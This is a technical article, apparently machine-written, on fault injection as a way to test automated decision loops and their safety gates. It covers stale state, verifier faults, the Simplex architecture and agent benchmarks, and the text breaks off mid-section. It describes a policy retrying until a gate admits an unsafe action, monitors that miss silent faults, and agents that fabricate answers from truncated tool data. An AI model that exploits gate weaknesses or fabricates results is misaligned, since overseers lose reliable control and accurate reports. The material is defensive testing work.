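# Fault injection as a stress test for automated decision loops: stale state, conflict and verifier faults

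## The decision loop, its safety gate and the faults put into it

Fault injection tests a system by breaking part of it on purpose and recording what happens. Engineers have used it on processor chips, railway signalling, cloud services, driver-assistance software and, more recently, language-model agents. Farooqui and Sangchoolie (2023), in *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems*, note that two functional safety standards recommend it, IEC 61508 for electronic systems in general and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between language-model agents, points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for engineers to wait for them to occur on their own.

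An automated decision loop is software that reads the state of equipment, picks an action, checks it, carries it out and starts again, usually without a person approving each step. Injecting faults into the loop tests whether unsafe actions get through when the reading is out of date, when commands or evidence contradict each other, or when the checker fails.

### Once round the loop

One example of a decision loop is a controller that saves electricity in a data centre by switching off idle servers. It observes from a status feed that server 12 has no jobs listed, and proposes switching that server off. It then verifies the proposal by querying a second component, such as a program that searches the job queue for work bound for server 12. If the answer is satisfactory, the controller releases the action by sending the command to the power switch, and the switch acts. The loop then observes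 again to check whether the server went down and whether the others are handling the load. The data centre keeps changing while these steps are carried out.

The decision policy proposes actions. It may be a one-line rule ("off after ten minutes without a job"), a learned controller or a language-model agent. The safety mechanism is everything added to prevent unsafe actions. Its central part is the safety gate, which commits each proposed action, refuses it or escalates it to a person. The gate relies on verifiers, components that evaluate the proposal or the evidence for it. It may also run a release check, which tests one last time, at the moment of action, that the state behind the approval has not changed. The mechanism also includes a fallback, which is what the system does when the gate refuses. As a rough test, a component belongs to the safety mechanism if the loop would still run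 without it, only less safely.

Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026), in *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control*, describe a loop with the same structure in mobile networks, where it controls a radio cell instead of a server. A planner detects low traffic and proposes putting the cell to sleep. The proposal omits information needed to judge whether this is safe, such as the spare capacity of neighbouring cells, so a separate executor can fetch evidence and consult verifiers before it decides. Another planner may reconfigure overlapping resources in the meantime, so the executor compares the resource's current version number with the approved one immediately before dispatch and refuses if they differ. A commit only permits the command's release, and the downstream network controller can still reject it.

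The server example has three faulty variants:

- **Stale state:** a job has arrived on server 12 since the controller read its status.
- **Conflict:** another controller is assigning work to server 12 while the first one is switching it off.
- **Verifier fault:** server 12 is busy, and the checker wrongly reports "idle".

All three faults cause the same damage, a lost job, and the policy may have worked as designed each time, but the remedies differ. A fresh reading fixes the stale case. It may not resolve the conflict if the other controller's assignment has not yet shown up anywhere, and it doesn't help with the broken checker if the gate gives the checker's result priority over the reading.

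### Fault, error and failure

Dependability research, which studies whether a system deserves the trust people place in it, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

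Suppose a network problem delays the status feed by thirty seconds. This delay is the fault. If a job arrives on server 12 during the delay, the controller's stored entry "idle" becomes wrong, and that wrong entry is the error. The failure occurs when the controller cuts the server's power and the job is lost. If no job arrives, the delay causes no error. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant, and a fault that causes an error active.

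Many errors never become failures. The policy may have no reason to touch server 12 that minute, or the safety gate may block the shutdown. The gate cannot prevent the network delay, and it may not correct the wrong entry, but it can stop the error from becoming a failure that kills a user's job.

Whether an event is called a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie describes a chain in which a fault, once activated, becomes an error, the error propagates and becomes a failure, and the failure of one system causes a fault in the next. When the checker wrongly reports "idle" because of some bug, that is a failure for its maintainers but a fault for the decision loop that depends on it.

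### The four parts of an injection experiment

The classic description comes from Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, who characterise a series of injection experiments by four sets, F, A, R and M. Applied to the server:

- **Faults (F)** are what the tester introduces, for instance delays of five to sixty seconds in the status feed.
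- **Activations (A)** are the inputs that set the system working and so exercise the fault, which here means the stream of arriving jobs.
- **Readouts (R)** are the records of each run: whether the delayed reading reached the policy, what the gate decided, whether the server held a job when the power went.
- **Measures (M)** are the figures the tester computes from all this.

Arlat and colleagues were most concerned with coverage, the probability that the safety mechanism handles a fault correctly, given that the fault is active. For example, a tester might delay the feed in 200 runs. In 50 of them, the policy never reads the feed during the delay, so the fault is never active. In the other 150, the policy reads a false "idle" and proposes the shutdown, and the gate stops 120 of those shutdowns. Coverage is 120 out of 150, or 80%. Counting the other 50 runs as successes would raise the figure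 to 85%, and adding more such runs would raise it further. Arlat and colleagues treat such runs as not significant when measuring how well the mechanism handles active faults.

They also distinguish errors that the system detects and then tolerates from those it apparently tolerates without detecting. The second outcome is hard to diagnose. If the job survives and the gate raised no alarm, the power command may have timed out for an unrelated reason, or the wrong entry may still be in memory and cause damage after the recording stops.

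Arlat and colleagues recommend statistically sampling faults and activations from those expected in operation to avoid biasing the estimate. Even then, coverage describes only what happens once a fault has occurred. Estimating the reliability of the whole system also requires knowing how often faults occur, which injection does not reveal. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer similarly noted in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (1997) that injection does not provide mean time between failures or availability.

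Hsueh and colleagues also describe a setup in which an injector draws on a library of faults, a workload generator keeps the target system busy, a monitor triggers data collection, an analyser processes the data, and a controller runs the experiment. These parts correspond fairly directly to Arlat's four sets.

### From chip pins to software agents

The early tools injected faults into hardware. Messaline, from the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, forced false signals onto the pins of chips, at up to 32 points at once, and researchers used it on a computerised railway control system. A sensor at each point detected whether the fault had become active. FIST, from Chalmers University in Sweden, bombarded one processor with heavy ions inside a vacuum chamber while a second, shielded from the beam, ran as a reference. Hsueh and colleagues describe both tools and the software tools that followed.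 Researchers turned to software because it needed no special hardware and could inject faults into applications and operating systems. One of these software tools, Ferrari, corrupted registers and memory on workstations. Many of the faults it placed in input and output routines went undetected because programs ran those routines less often.

Software also let testers choose between planting a fault that produces an error and writing the error directly into the system's state. *An Experimental Comparison of Fault and Error Injection* (Christmansson, Hiller and Rimén, 1998) compared the two methods using 1,600 software faults and 5,400 errors in an embedded real-time system. For server 12, fault injection delays the status feed, while error injection overwrites the stored status with "idle".

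Chaos engineering later took the practice into live online services. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test suite for language-model agents, traces chaos engineering to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that deliberately caused failures in production systems. Research on automated driving tested the decision loop itself. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) ran openpilot, a driving agent that steers and brakes some production cars, in simulation and fed it false radar, camera and car-sensor data. They used a hazard analysis to choose when to inject faults, for example when the car was already too close to the one ahead and closing in. This exposed more hazards than random injection did. They recorded separately whether a fault changed the outputs, compared with a fault-free run, and whether the car entered a hazardous state,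 such as leaving its lane.

With language-model agents, the faults moved into the content of messages. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects wrong content, timing failures and malformed replies at the interface through which an agent calls external tools. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) suppress an airline booking change while the booking tool still reports success, so the agent may tell a customer that the flight has changed when it has not. They count a run as triggered only when the intervention takes effect and the agent receives the faulty report, a check that serves much the same purpose as Messaline's sensors did on a circuit board.

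### An untrusted controller behind a trusted one

The idea of running an unproven policy behind a simple safeguard predates language models by decades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented the Simplex architecture as a way to upgrade control software in a running plant even if the new version contained errors. The usual protection, in which several identical computers voted on each output, did not allow this. Upgrading a minority of the computers had no effect because the majority outvoted them, and upgrading the majority meant that faulty outputs from a bug in the new version would win the vote.

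Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the alternative with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting routine correct but cannot prove a fast one correct. They run the fast one through an interface that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. A quick pass checks that the output is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow routine sorts the items instead. The system always sorts correctly, whatever the fast routine does, and is usually fast.

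Commands to a physical plant are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is right. Simplex uses a weaker test, which is whether the resulting state would still lie within the stability margin. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and lets the rest through. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one derived from the 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

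The server has an easy fallback, which is to stay on. An aircraft has no comparable safe state, so its fallback has to be a working controller.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) restates the pattern for learned policies and language-model planners. The pattern is attractive because the safety argument should depend on the gate, so developers can retrain or replace the policy without repeating the argument. This requires at least that the policy cannot bypass the gate, and the benefit is easy to lose by accident. Suppose a gate wrongly admits 5% of unsafe proposals, and the policy submits another candidate after every refusal. If every candidate is unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it admits one within *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>k</sup>, which is about 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. If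 the errors are perfectly correlated, the chance stays at 5% however often the policy retries. The error rate measured on single proposals is therefore not enough to determine the risk from a policy that retries.

A gate can also do no better than its information allows. Suppose the status feed has frozen at "idle". A gate that relies on this feed receives the same input whether the server is idle or busy, so it releases the shutdown equally often in both cases. Wan and colleagues prove a general bound for two situations that call for different safe decisions:

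α + β + δ ≥ 1

In this formula, α is the risk of permitting an unsafe action, 1 − β is the required usefulness, or how reliably the gate must permit a safe action, and δ measures how well the available information distinguishes the two situations. When the feed is frozen, δ is zero, so a gate that permits 90% of shutdowns when the server is idle has at least a 90% chance of permitting one when it is busy. Tuning the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the gate needs another source of information.

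### Three rates from 100 proposals

Say the policy proposes 100 shutdowns during a test, 80 of them safe and 20 unsafe, with the following results.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out | 70 | 4 | 74 |
| Blocked by the gate | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Total proposed | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The unsafe-commit rate is the share of proposed actions that are unsafe and carried out by the system, here 4%. The safe-commit yield is the share that are safe and carried out, here 70%. A false refusal is a safe action that the gate blocks, and there are ten here. Reading the rates together matters because a gate that blocked everything would have an unsafe-commit rate of zero but save no electricity.

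Liu and colleagues define the first two rates as fractions of all candidate actions. Comparisons between results can mislead when the denominators differ. The unsafe shutdowns that went ahead were 4% of all proposals but 5.4% of the 74 shutdowns carried out. The ten false refusals were 10% of all proposals but 12.5% of the safe ones.

"Safe" and "unsafe" in the table refer to the test's ground truth. In a simulation, the tester knows whether server 12 had a job on it at the moment of shutdown. The executor that Liu and colleagues test has no access to these labels while it is deciding. The scoring must not rely on the executor's information about the system's state either, because a shutdown approved on a stale "idle" would then count as safe.

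## How a fault injector is designed

Before writing any code to delay the status feed of server 12, a tester must decide where in the loop to add the delay, whether it starts at a random moment or when a job is already on its way to the server, and whether it lasts for one reading or until the test ends. The tester must also decide whether the controller receives an error message or an old reading that looks like a new one. These choices affect the results so strongly that two tests of nominally the same fault may not be comparable.

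Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, write down most of these choices as a five-part description of a fault:

F = (τ, a, d, s, h)

A fault is described by its type τ, the condition a that activates it, its duration d, its severity s and the hazard h that the tester expects to follow. In one study, the faults corrupt the high-level commands that a planner gives to a simulated car, such as which checkpoint to drive to next. The same description also fits server 12.

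| Part | Simulated car | Server 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Type (τ) | The command leads past a required checkpoint | The status reading arrives late |
| Activation condition (a) | The car nears the point where it must head for the checkpoint | A job is on its way to the server |
| Duration (d) | Persistent, or with partial recovery | One reading, or until the test ends |
| Severity (s) | From a late approach to a complete bypass | A delay of 5 to 60 seconds |
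| Expected hazard (h) | The mission fails although the car drives safely | The shutdown kills the job |

The expected hazard determines what the tester needs to record. Without protection, Tsai and Hariri's car completed its mission in 44% of 108 runs. Adding a Simplex-style monitor that checked only driving safety didn't change this rate. The monitor detected none of the mission faults, which is unsurprising because it doesn't track checkpoints. Another monitor, which compared the car's present state with the mission rules, detected faults in 41% of runs but often intervened too late, and success stayed at 44%. Only a monitor that predicted whether the car could still finish its mission raised the success rate, to 73%, an improvement that a tester recording only collisions would have missed.

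### Location and type

The five parts leave out location because Tsai and Hariri always inject into the planner's commands. Where testers can choose the location, it can matter more than anything else. When Rubaiyat and colleagues tested openpilot, they put faults into both the camera images and the results that the vision software computed from them. In their hazard-guided runs, errors in the computed lane positions led to a hazard in 99.8% of the cases where the fault became active. Simulated fog in the images never led to one. Errors in the camera's estimate of the distance to the car ahead also caused no hazards in 557 active cases, because openpilot relied mainly on radar for that distance.

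Injecting a fault into a component's output skips whatever the component does to tolerate bad input. This makes hazards easier to produce, but the tester has to argue that some real input could cause the same wrong output.

For server 12, the result of the test depends on which components share the fault. If the injector delays the feed at its source, the controller and any verifier that reads the same feed both receive old data. If it delays only the controller's connection, the verifier still has a fresh reading and can catch the mistake, so a gate that passes this test may still fail when the injector delays the feed at its source.

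Testbeds for language-model agents usually inject faults at the boundaries between components. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, placed interceptors between an agent and its tools, its language model, its guardrail (a check that blocks forbidden requests) and the other agents it delegates work to. An interceptor is code that receives each call and can delay it, return an error, replace the reply or send the call to the wrong recipient. The agent's own program does not change, so Zhang and colleagues could use the same injection points in five applications whose agents were built with three software frameworks. The injector in *ReliabilityBench* wraps only the tool calls.

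An interceptor can also imitate an error badly. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) therefore let real components produce some of the faults in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. To deny an agent access to a file, they remove the file's permissions so that the operating system refuses the request. A local web server returns genuine "unavailable" and "unauthorised" replies. Interceptors produce most of the other fault types, including timeouts, missing files and truncated results. The fault types a test needs depend on the safety claim it is meant to support.

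### Chance per step and exposure per task

The simplest trigger is a random draw at every step. In *ReliabilityBench*, and in the benchmark of Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, an intensity λ sets the probability that a tool call meets a fault. A call escapes with probability 1 − λ. If the draws are independent, all n calls of a task escape with probability (1 − λ)<sup>n</sup>, so

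P(at least one fault) = 1 − (1 − λ)<sup>n</sup>

For λ = 0.1 and n = 8, this is 1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 57%, so a 10% fault rate per step disturbs more than half of the eight-step tasks.

The effect on comparisons is easy to underestimate. Suppose an agent handles 80% of faults correctly, however long the task, and any mishandled fault ruins the task. If the chance of a fault at each step is 0.1, the chance that a given step ruins the task is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

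| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one fault | Expected number of faults | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0.2 | 96% |
| 8 | 57% | 0.8 | 85% |
| 20 | 88% | 2.0 | 67% |

Success falls from 96% to 67% even though the agent handles faults equally well throughout. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the agent handles faults badly in long tasks.

Leaving out the tasks that met no fault helps but doesn't quite solve the problem, because the remaining two-step tasks average 1.05 faults and the remaining eight-step tasks average 1.4. The tester can instead report success per fault, inject exactly one fault per task, or adjust λ to the task's length. For example, exposing half the tasks to at least one fault requires a λ of 29% for two-step tasks and 8.3% for eight-step tasks.

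*ReliabilityBench* has this problem in a mild form. Its fault profile labelled λ = 0.2 makes 17.5% of calls fail. Scheduling tasks average 2.1 calls and travel tasks 5.4, which implies that about 33% of scheduling tasks and 65% of travel tasks encounter at least one fault.

The number of steps also depends on the policy. *ReliabilityBench* compares ReAct, an agent design that alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds self-criticism after a failure. ReAct made 1.2 additional calls per fault and Reflexion 1.8, and each additional call is another chance to encounter a fault. ReAct encountered 47 faults and recovered from 81% of them, while Reflexion encountered 52 and recovered from 67%. *ReliabilityBench* presents this as an advantage of the simpler design. That may be right, but the two designs did not face the same faults, and the fault counts exclude replies that the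 injector altered without an error message.

The benchmark comprises 1,280 runs on 20 tasks with two models of the 2024 generation, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Its best-known figure, a fall in success from 96.9% to 88.1%, comes from rewording the tasks, not from injecting faults. Raising the fault intensity from zero to the 0.2 profile reduced success by 7.5% for ReAct and 10% for Reflexion. Among the fault types, success was lowest under rate limits, where a service temporarily refuses further requests, at 93.75%, compared with 98.75% under timeouts. With 80 runs per type, these rates correspond to five failures and one failure, too few to rank the fault types with confidence.

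### Random moments and dangerous ones

Injecting faults at random times wastes most runs if the system is vulnerable only briefly. Suppose a late reading can do harm only while a job is on its way to server 12, which is 2% of the time, and that the job is then lost in 40% of cases. Random injection loses one job per 125 injections on average, while injecting only when a job is on its way loses one per 2.5.

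Testers of driving software have used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control, to find such moments systematically. The analyst lists the accidents to avoid and the hazardous states that lead to them, then goes through the controller's commands. A command can be dangerous when it is missing but needed, present but not needed, badly timed, or of the wrong length. The analyst then works out the situations in which each of these applies. For instance, acceleration is dangerous when the gap to the car ahead is short and shrinking, which is the situation Rubaiyat and colleagues used as a trigger. They measured the gap as headway time, the distance divided by the car's own speed, and set the limit at two to three seconds.

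A 2018 study ran 5,640 guided and 5,640 random injections across five driving scenarios. A guided fault became active only if its trigger condition occurred, which happened in 3,678 runs. Of these active faults, 1,316 (35.8%) led to a hazard. All the random faults became active, and 1,634 (29.0%) led to a hazard. An active guided fault was therefore more likely to lead to a hazard, but random injection found more hazards in total from the same number of runs.

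Even the advantage per active fault is smaller than it looks. The guided trigger rarely fired for some faults that seldom cause hazards, such as a radar image of a car that isn't there, and this raised the average hazard rate for guided faults. Applying the guided hazard rates to the mix of faults in the random runs lowers that average from 35.8% to about 31%. Durations also differed, because guided faults ended when the dangerous situation did, while random ones continued to the end of the run. The study supports context triggers only weakly.

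Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. They flipped pairs of bits in the weights of openpilot's neural network, as cosmic rays or low voltage might, and let the software drive in the CARLA simulator. Their method searches for the bits that distort the driving most and uses rules derived from STPA to decide when to flip them. They ran 400 simulations with each kind of timing they compared, choosing the bits by the same method throughout.

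| Outcome | Random timing | Timing by context |
|---|---|---|
| Following distance too short | 31% | 42.25% |
| Lane departure | 68% | 76% |
| Forward collision | 21.5% | 24.5% |
| Side collision | 59% | 61% |
| Average time to hazard | 6.50 s | 3.64 s |

Context timing produced more hazards, and sooner. The collision figures differ by only 12 and 8 runs out of 400, which could easily be chance. The "random" timing was also partly guided, since Zhao and colleagues drew it from a 20-second window in which the car was moving fast and was close to the one ahead. The effect might have been larger against a fully random baseline.

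The paper reports that the combined method finds 29.56 times as many hazards as the strongest baseline. Most of that gain comes from choosing the right bits. With random timing, the same bit search produces 24.75 times as many hazards as the baseline, so better timing adds a factor of about 1.2. Better timing didn't help where the chosen bits did little damage. For bits picked at random, the rate of short following distances was 0.5% with random or better timing, and for another baseline, the rate fell from 3% to 1.5% with better timing.

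A failure rate measured only at dangerous moments does not apply to normal operation. In the server example, 40% of injections lost a job because the tester injected faults only during the dangerous 2% of the time. The average over all moments is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%, assuming that no injection during the other 98% would lose a job. Guided injection cannot test that assumption because it misses situations the analyst overlooked, so some random runs are still worthwhile.

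### Duration and severity

How long a fault lasts determines whether retrying helps. Kaynar and colleagues divide their nine fault types into transient and persistent ones. A timeout, network error or locked database is transient and has a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, so it clears within three retries 87.5% of the time. A denied permission or truncated result is persistent and recurs however often the agent repeats the call, so the agent has to find another source or report that the data are unavailable.

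*ReliabilityBench* decides at random, independently for each call, whether the call fails. At a failure rate of 17.5%, a call and its retry both fail only about 3% of the time, so a single retry overcomes most timeouts. In the testbed of Kaynar and colleagues, a single retry overcomes half of the timeouts. Results reported for "timeouts" in two benchmarks can therefore come from tasks of quite different difficulty.

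Babu and Agrawal's results also seem to depend on this. Their simplest recovery method, which just repeats the failed call, completed 73% of the tasks affected by outdated information and 86% of those affected by contradictory evidence. Repeating a call to a source that stays out of date, such as a frozen status feed, should not help at all. But their injector makes a new random choice for each recovery attempt, so the outdated answer often seems to have disappeared by itself.

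A fault can also outlast its cause. The bit flips that Zhao and colleagues simulate happen in an instant, but the wrong weights stay in memory and affect the processing of every later camera image. The relevant duration for the loop is how long it uses the wrong information.

A fault injector needs several severity levels, because safety gates often have thresholds. Suppose the gate for server 12 rejects any reading older than 20 seconds. It would catch every delayed reading in a test with 60-second delays and none in a test with 10-second delays, even though a job can arrive within 10 seconds. The injector therefore has to use a range of delays to show where protection begins.

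Normal variation in the system can also mask a fault's intended severity. Zhang and colleagues added a delay of about 15 seconds to two kinds of operation. For short tool calls, the median measured increase was 15.0 seconds. Work delegated to another agent varies in duration anyway, and its measured change ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower.

### Loud and silent faults

A loud fault produces an error message, a refusal or a timeout, while a silent fault returns something plausible. For example, a status feed fails loudly when it reports "connection lost" and silently when it keeps sending yesterday's "idle".

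Kaynar and colleagues tested language-model agents based on four models on 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, in 2,100 runs with injected faults. A separate model compared each final answer with the known correct one and graded it as correct, an honest failure, or a fabrication, meaning that the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value. The agents were correct in 45.6% of runs, failed honestly in 37.1% and fabricated in 17.3%. The share of correct answers ranged from 19% for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, to 68% for DeepSeek-V4.

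Denied permissions led to honest failure in 78.1% of runs and to fabrication in 15.3%. Truncated but plausible data led to fabrication in 38.3%. For example, one agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750.

Different faults affect different calls, which might explain part of this gap. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that changed only the reply and kept the call and the persistence of the fault constant. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial reply and in 16.0% after an explicit denial. This is good evidence that the content of the reply matters, although the difference was small for the smallest model (37% against 33%). The evidence is weaker for their broader claim that the fault type matters more than the model. Fault type explains about 6% of the variation in fabrication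 and the model about 4%, which leaves most of it unexplained.

The agents rarely checked bad data. In 91% of the runs where a fault returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor, a stronger language model that steps in after errors, and combined it with code that compares the final answer with the tool outputs. This reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for truncated data. In 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data, the monitor never acted because no error appeared. The code's comparison often failed too, because a sum over half the rows agrees with the rows the agent received. Instructing the agent never to fabricate did not reduce fabrication on truncated data.

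Babu and Agrawal found a similar divide in a benchmark of 100 synthetic tasks. For faults with a detectable signal, their orchestrator, which diagnoses a failure and selects a matching remedy, completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for simple retrying and 70.1% for a fixed workflow. Removing the orchestrator's verifier did not change its success rate under these faults. When they replaced correct tool outputs with plausible wrong ones, every method without a verifier returned undetected wrong answers, in 13.2% to 17.6% of cases, while the orchestrator with its verifier returned none.

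That zero is little evidence about real verifiers, because this one used the benchmark's own success criteria. Babu and Agrawal also count outdated information among the detectable faults, and their orchestrator handled all of it correctly. This tests recovery after something has flagged the information as outdated, but in a live loop, noticing that it is outdated is often the hard part.

### Checking the injector

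An injector is software too, and it can miss its target or disturb something else. The basic safeguard is a control run of the same task without the fault. Babu and Agrawal first confirmed that all their tasks worked without faults. Zhao and colleagues found that the simulated car left its lane in 1% of runs without faults, so the 1% they measured with random bit flips indicates no effect.

With language models, one clean run may not be enough, because the same input can produce different behaviour. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by running their agents on a local model that always selects the most likely next word. Separately, they used a commercially hosted model at its most deterministic setting to diagnose faults from execution records. When they repeated the run, the model's first-choice diagnosis changed in 48% of cases.

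The tester also needs proof that the fault took effect, and a record that the injector ran is weak proof. In 118 of the 2,100 faulted runs by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. The fault that truncates data fired in 307 of 324 runs, but in 84 of those it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. The reported fabrication rate of 38.3% covers all 324 runs. If every fabrication occurred in the 223 runs where the fault changed the data, the rate there would be 56%, so the published figure may considerably understate how often agents fabricate when data is truncated.

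Zhang and colleagues logged each activation in a separate record and compared every faulty run with its clean counterpart. For instance, a forced loop had to show at least three identical calls, and an oversized reply had to exceed 1.3 times the clean size. When a case failed the check, they repaired the injector instead of discarding the case, because discarding failures would have biased the set toward easy cases. They also removed all traces of the injection from the records before asking five language models to diagnose them. The models listed a failed tool among their top three diagnoses in 23 to 25 of 25 cases, but a bypassed guardrail in at most one.

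The guardrail result is less clear than it seems. The audit is supposed to confirm that the guardrail approved a request it should have blocked, but Zhang and colleagues explain the poor result partly by the guardrail's approval of benign inputs in the clean run. If the clean run also ended in approval, forcing an approval changed nothing, and the models had no fault to find.

An injector's side effects are harder to spot. For example, an injector that delays the status feed by pausing the controller's whole program also delays the safety gate, so the test measures a different fault. The tester can guard against this by running the injector with a delay of zero seconds and checking that the results match those of a run without it. Zhang and colleagues took a similar precaution with their forced loops by using separate arguments for the repeated calls, so that the repetition would not disrupt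 the agent's other work.

When testers compare several systems, they also need to give each one the same faults. They usually do this with a seed, a starting number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Babu and Agrawal describe their fault schedules as matched, but they compute the seed partly from the method's name, so different methods can draw different faults on the same task. This may explain why the rate of undetected errors ranged from 13.2% to 17.6% among their methods without a verifier, although none of these methods could detect a silent fault. Comparisons that depend on small differences need properly paired runs, which a later section covers.

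Recovery mechanisms can hide a fault before it reaches the component under test. If the network library retries a failed request on its own, the failure may never reach the controller of server 12. Such retries should stay on in a test of the complete loop, but they interfere with a test of the gate alone. The tester has to log them in both cases, because otherwise the gate will appear to have handled faults that the network library handled.

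Retries can also make a fault worse by adding load to an already degraded service. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that the same injection into a live cloud system can therefore differ in severity, duration and reach between runs, so two agents tested separately may face different problems. They instead inject each fault once in a real cluster, confirm that it had the intended effect, and save everything observable through the diagnostic tools, so that every agent investigates the same incident. The benchmark contains 754 cases covering 57 fault types.

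Saved incidents also let researchers examine how an agent reached its answer. The best of eleven models identified the faulty component and the fault type in 78% of cases on one application and 68% on another. In 33.1% and 29.4% of cases, GPT-5 gave the correct diagnosis without collecting all the evidence for it. A correct outcome under an injected fault is therefore weak evidence that the agent understood the fault.

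A saved incident is suitable for testing diagnosis, where the agent only observes, but it cannot show the effects of a controller's actions. If the controller switches off server 12, the next reading has to show the consequences. Testing the whole decision loop therefore still requires a simulator or a live system, with all the variation between runs that Wang and colleagues set out to avoid.

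## Stale state: acting on a picture of the world that has changed

Every shutdown of server 12 relies on information about the past, because some time always passes between the status reading and the power cut. Usually this does no harm. People call the reading "stale" in three different senses:

- **Age:** the reading is older than some limit.
- **Version:** the object has changed since the reading.
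- **Relevance:** a change since the reading has made the proposed action wrong.

Only a relevant change causes damage, but many defences check age or version instead because these are easier to measure. Old readings, version changes and relevant changes often occur separately. Suppose the gate counts a reading as old after 20 seconds, and server 12's record has a version number that rises whenever anyone changes it.

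| Between the reading and the shutdown | Old? | New version? | Shutdown wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens for ten minutes | Yes | No | No |
| A job arrives within 50 milliseconds | No | Yes | Yes |
| A technician corrects the server's listed location within 50 milliseconds | No | Yes | No |
| A job arrives and finishes within ten seconds | No | Yes | Depends on what the job left behind |
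| Server 13, which holds the only other copy of a database on server 12, fails within 50 milliseconds | No | No | Yes |

When a job arrives and finishes, the server's status goes from "idle" to "busy" and back. Comparing the two status values therefore doesn't reveal the change, which programmers call the ABA problem. Comparing version numbers does, because the number has risen by two. Shutting down the server can still do harm even though it is idle again. If the job left results in memory for a second job to collect, the shutdown destroys them.

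Harmless differences between a system's picture of the world and the world itself can be far more common than harmful ones. In *LAST-V2X*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested driver-assistance applications that rely on radio messages from traffic lights and other vehicles. They simulated each scene with two cars that had the same software, route and starting point. The first car acted on the messages, while a "shadow" car acted on the true state of the simulated world. In 60 of 112 scenes, most of them ordinary traffic without injected faults, the first car made at least one decision while its picture was wrong. There was only one scene in which it broke the safety rule while the shadow car stayed safe.

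### The gap between check and use

Suppose the controller reads the status and takes two seconds to choose an action. The gate then checks the status again, and a tenth of a second later the switch cuts the power. The gate's check can catch a job that arrived during those two seconds, but not one that arrives after the check. Security researchers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. Checking closer to the action shortens the gap but cannot close it as long as the check and the action are separate steps.

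In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents and scripts propose changes to database records that represented jobs, stored files and access rights. One safeguard reread the record, checked it and then wrote the change unconditionally. When the test forced another program's change between the check and the write, 45.5% of decisions led to unsafe writes, the same rate as with no check.

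When the other changes arrived at random times, the same safeguard let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes. Without any check, the rate reached 66% in one configuration with many competing writers. The rates differ because the simulated agents spent up to 0.3 seconds thinking, while the late check and the write together took a fraction of a millisecond, leaving only a tiny gap for another change to arrive. A test with random timing would therefore make the late check look almost perfect. That might be accurate for this database, but a power switch that takes two seconds to respond leaves a gap thousands of times longer.

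Human approval can stretch the gap to minutes. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, examined a system in which several coding sessions share files. One session reads a file and queues a change for approval, while another session changes the same file. When the queued change is approved, the system checks that the permission is still valid but not whether the file has changed, so it overwrites the newer version. This happened in the only live run that reached this situation.

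### Age limits, version numbers, leases and fresh reads

An age limit needs only a timestamp. The gate subtracts the time on the reading from the current time and refuses the action if the difference exceeds the limit. In the applications that Wu and colleagues tested, the limit is 0.3 or 0.5 seconds for messages from other vehicles and one second for traffic-light messages.

An age limit misses changes that happen within the limit and rejects older readings that are still correct. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for queued approvals, a short limit rejects careful reviews, while a long one admits changes that conflict with quick edits. Age limits also depend on timestamps that show when a reading was taken. If a broken traffic-light controller keeps sending "green" with the current time, the old reading will pass the limit.

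A version comparison detects changes however quickly they happen. The usual form is compare-and-set, which for server 12 could work like this:

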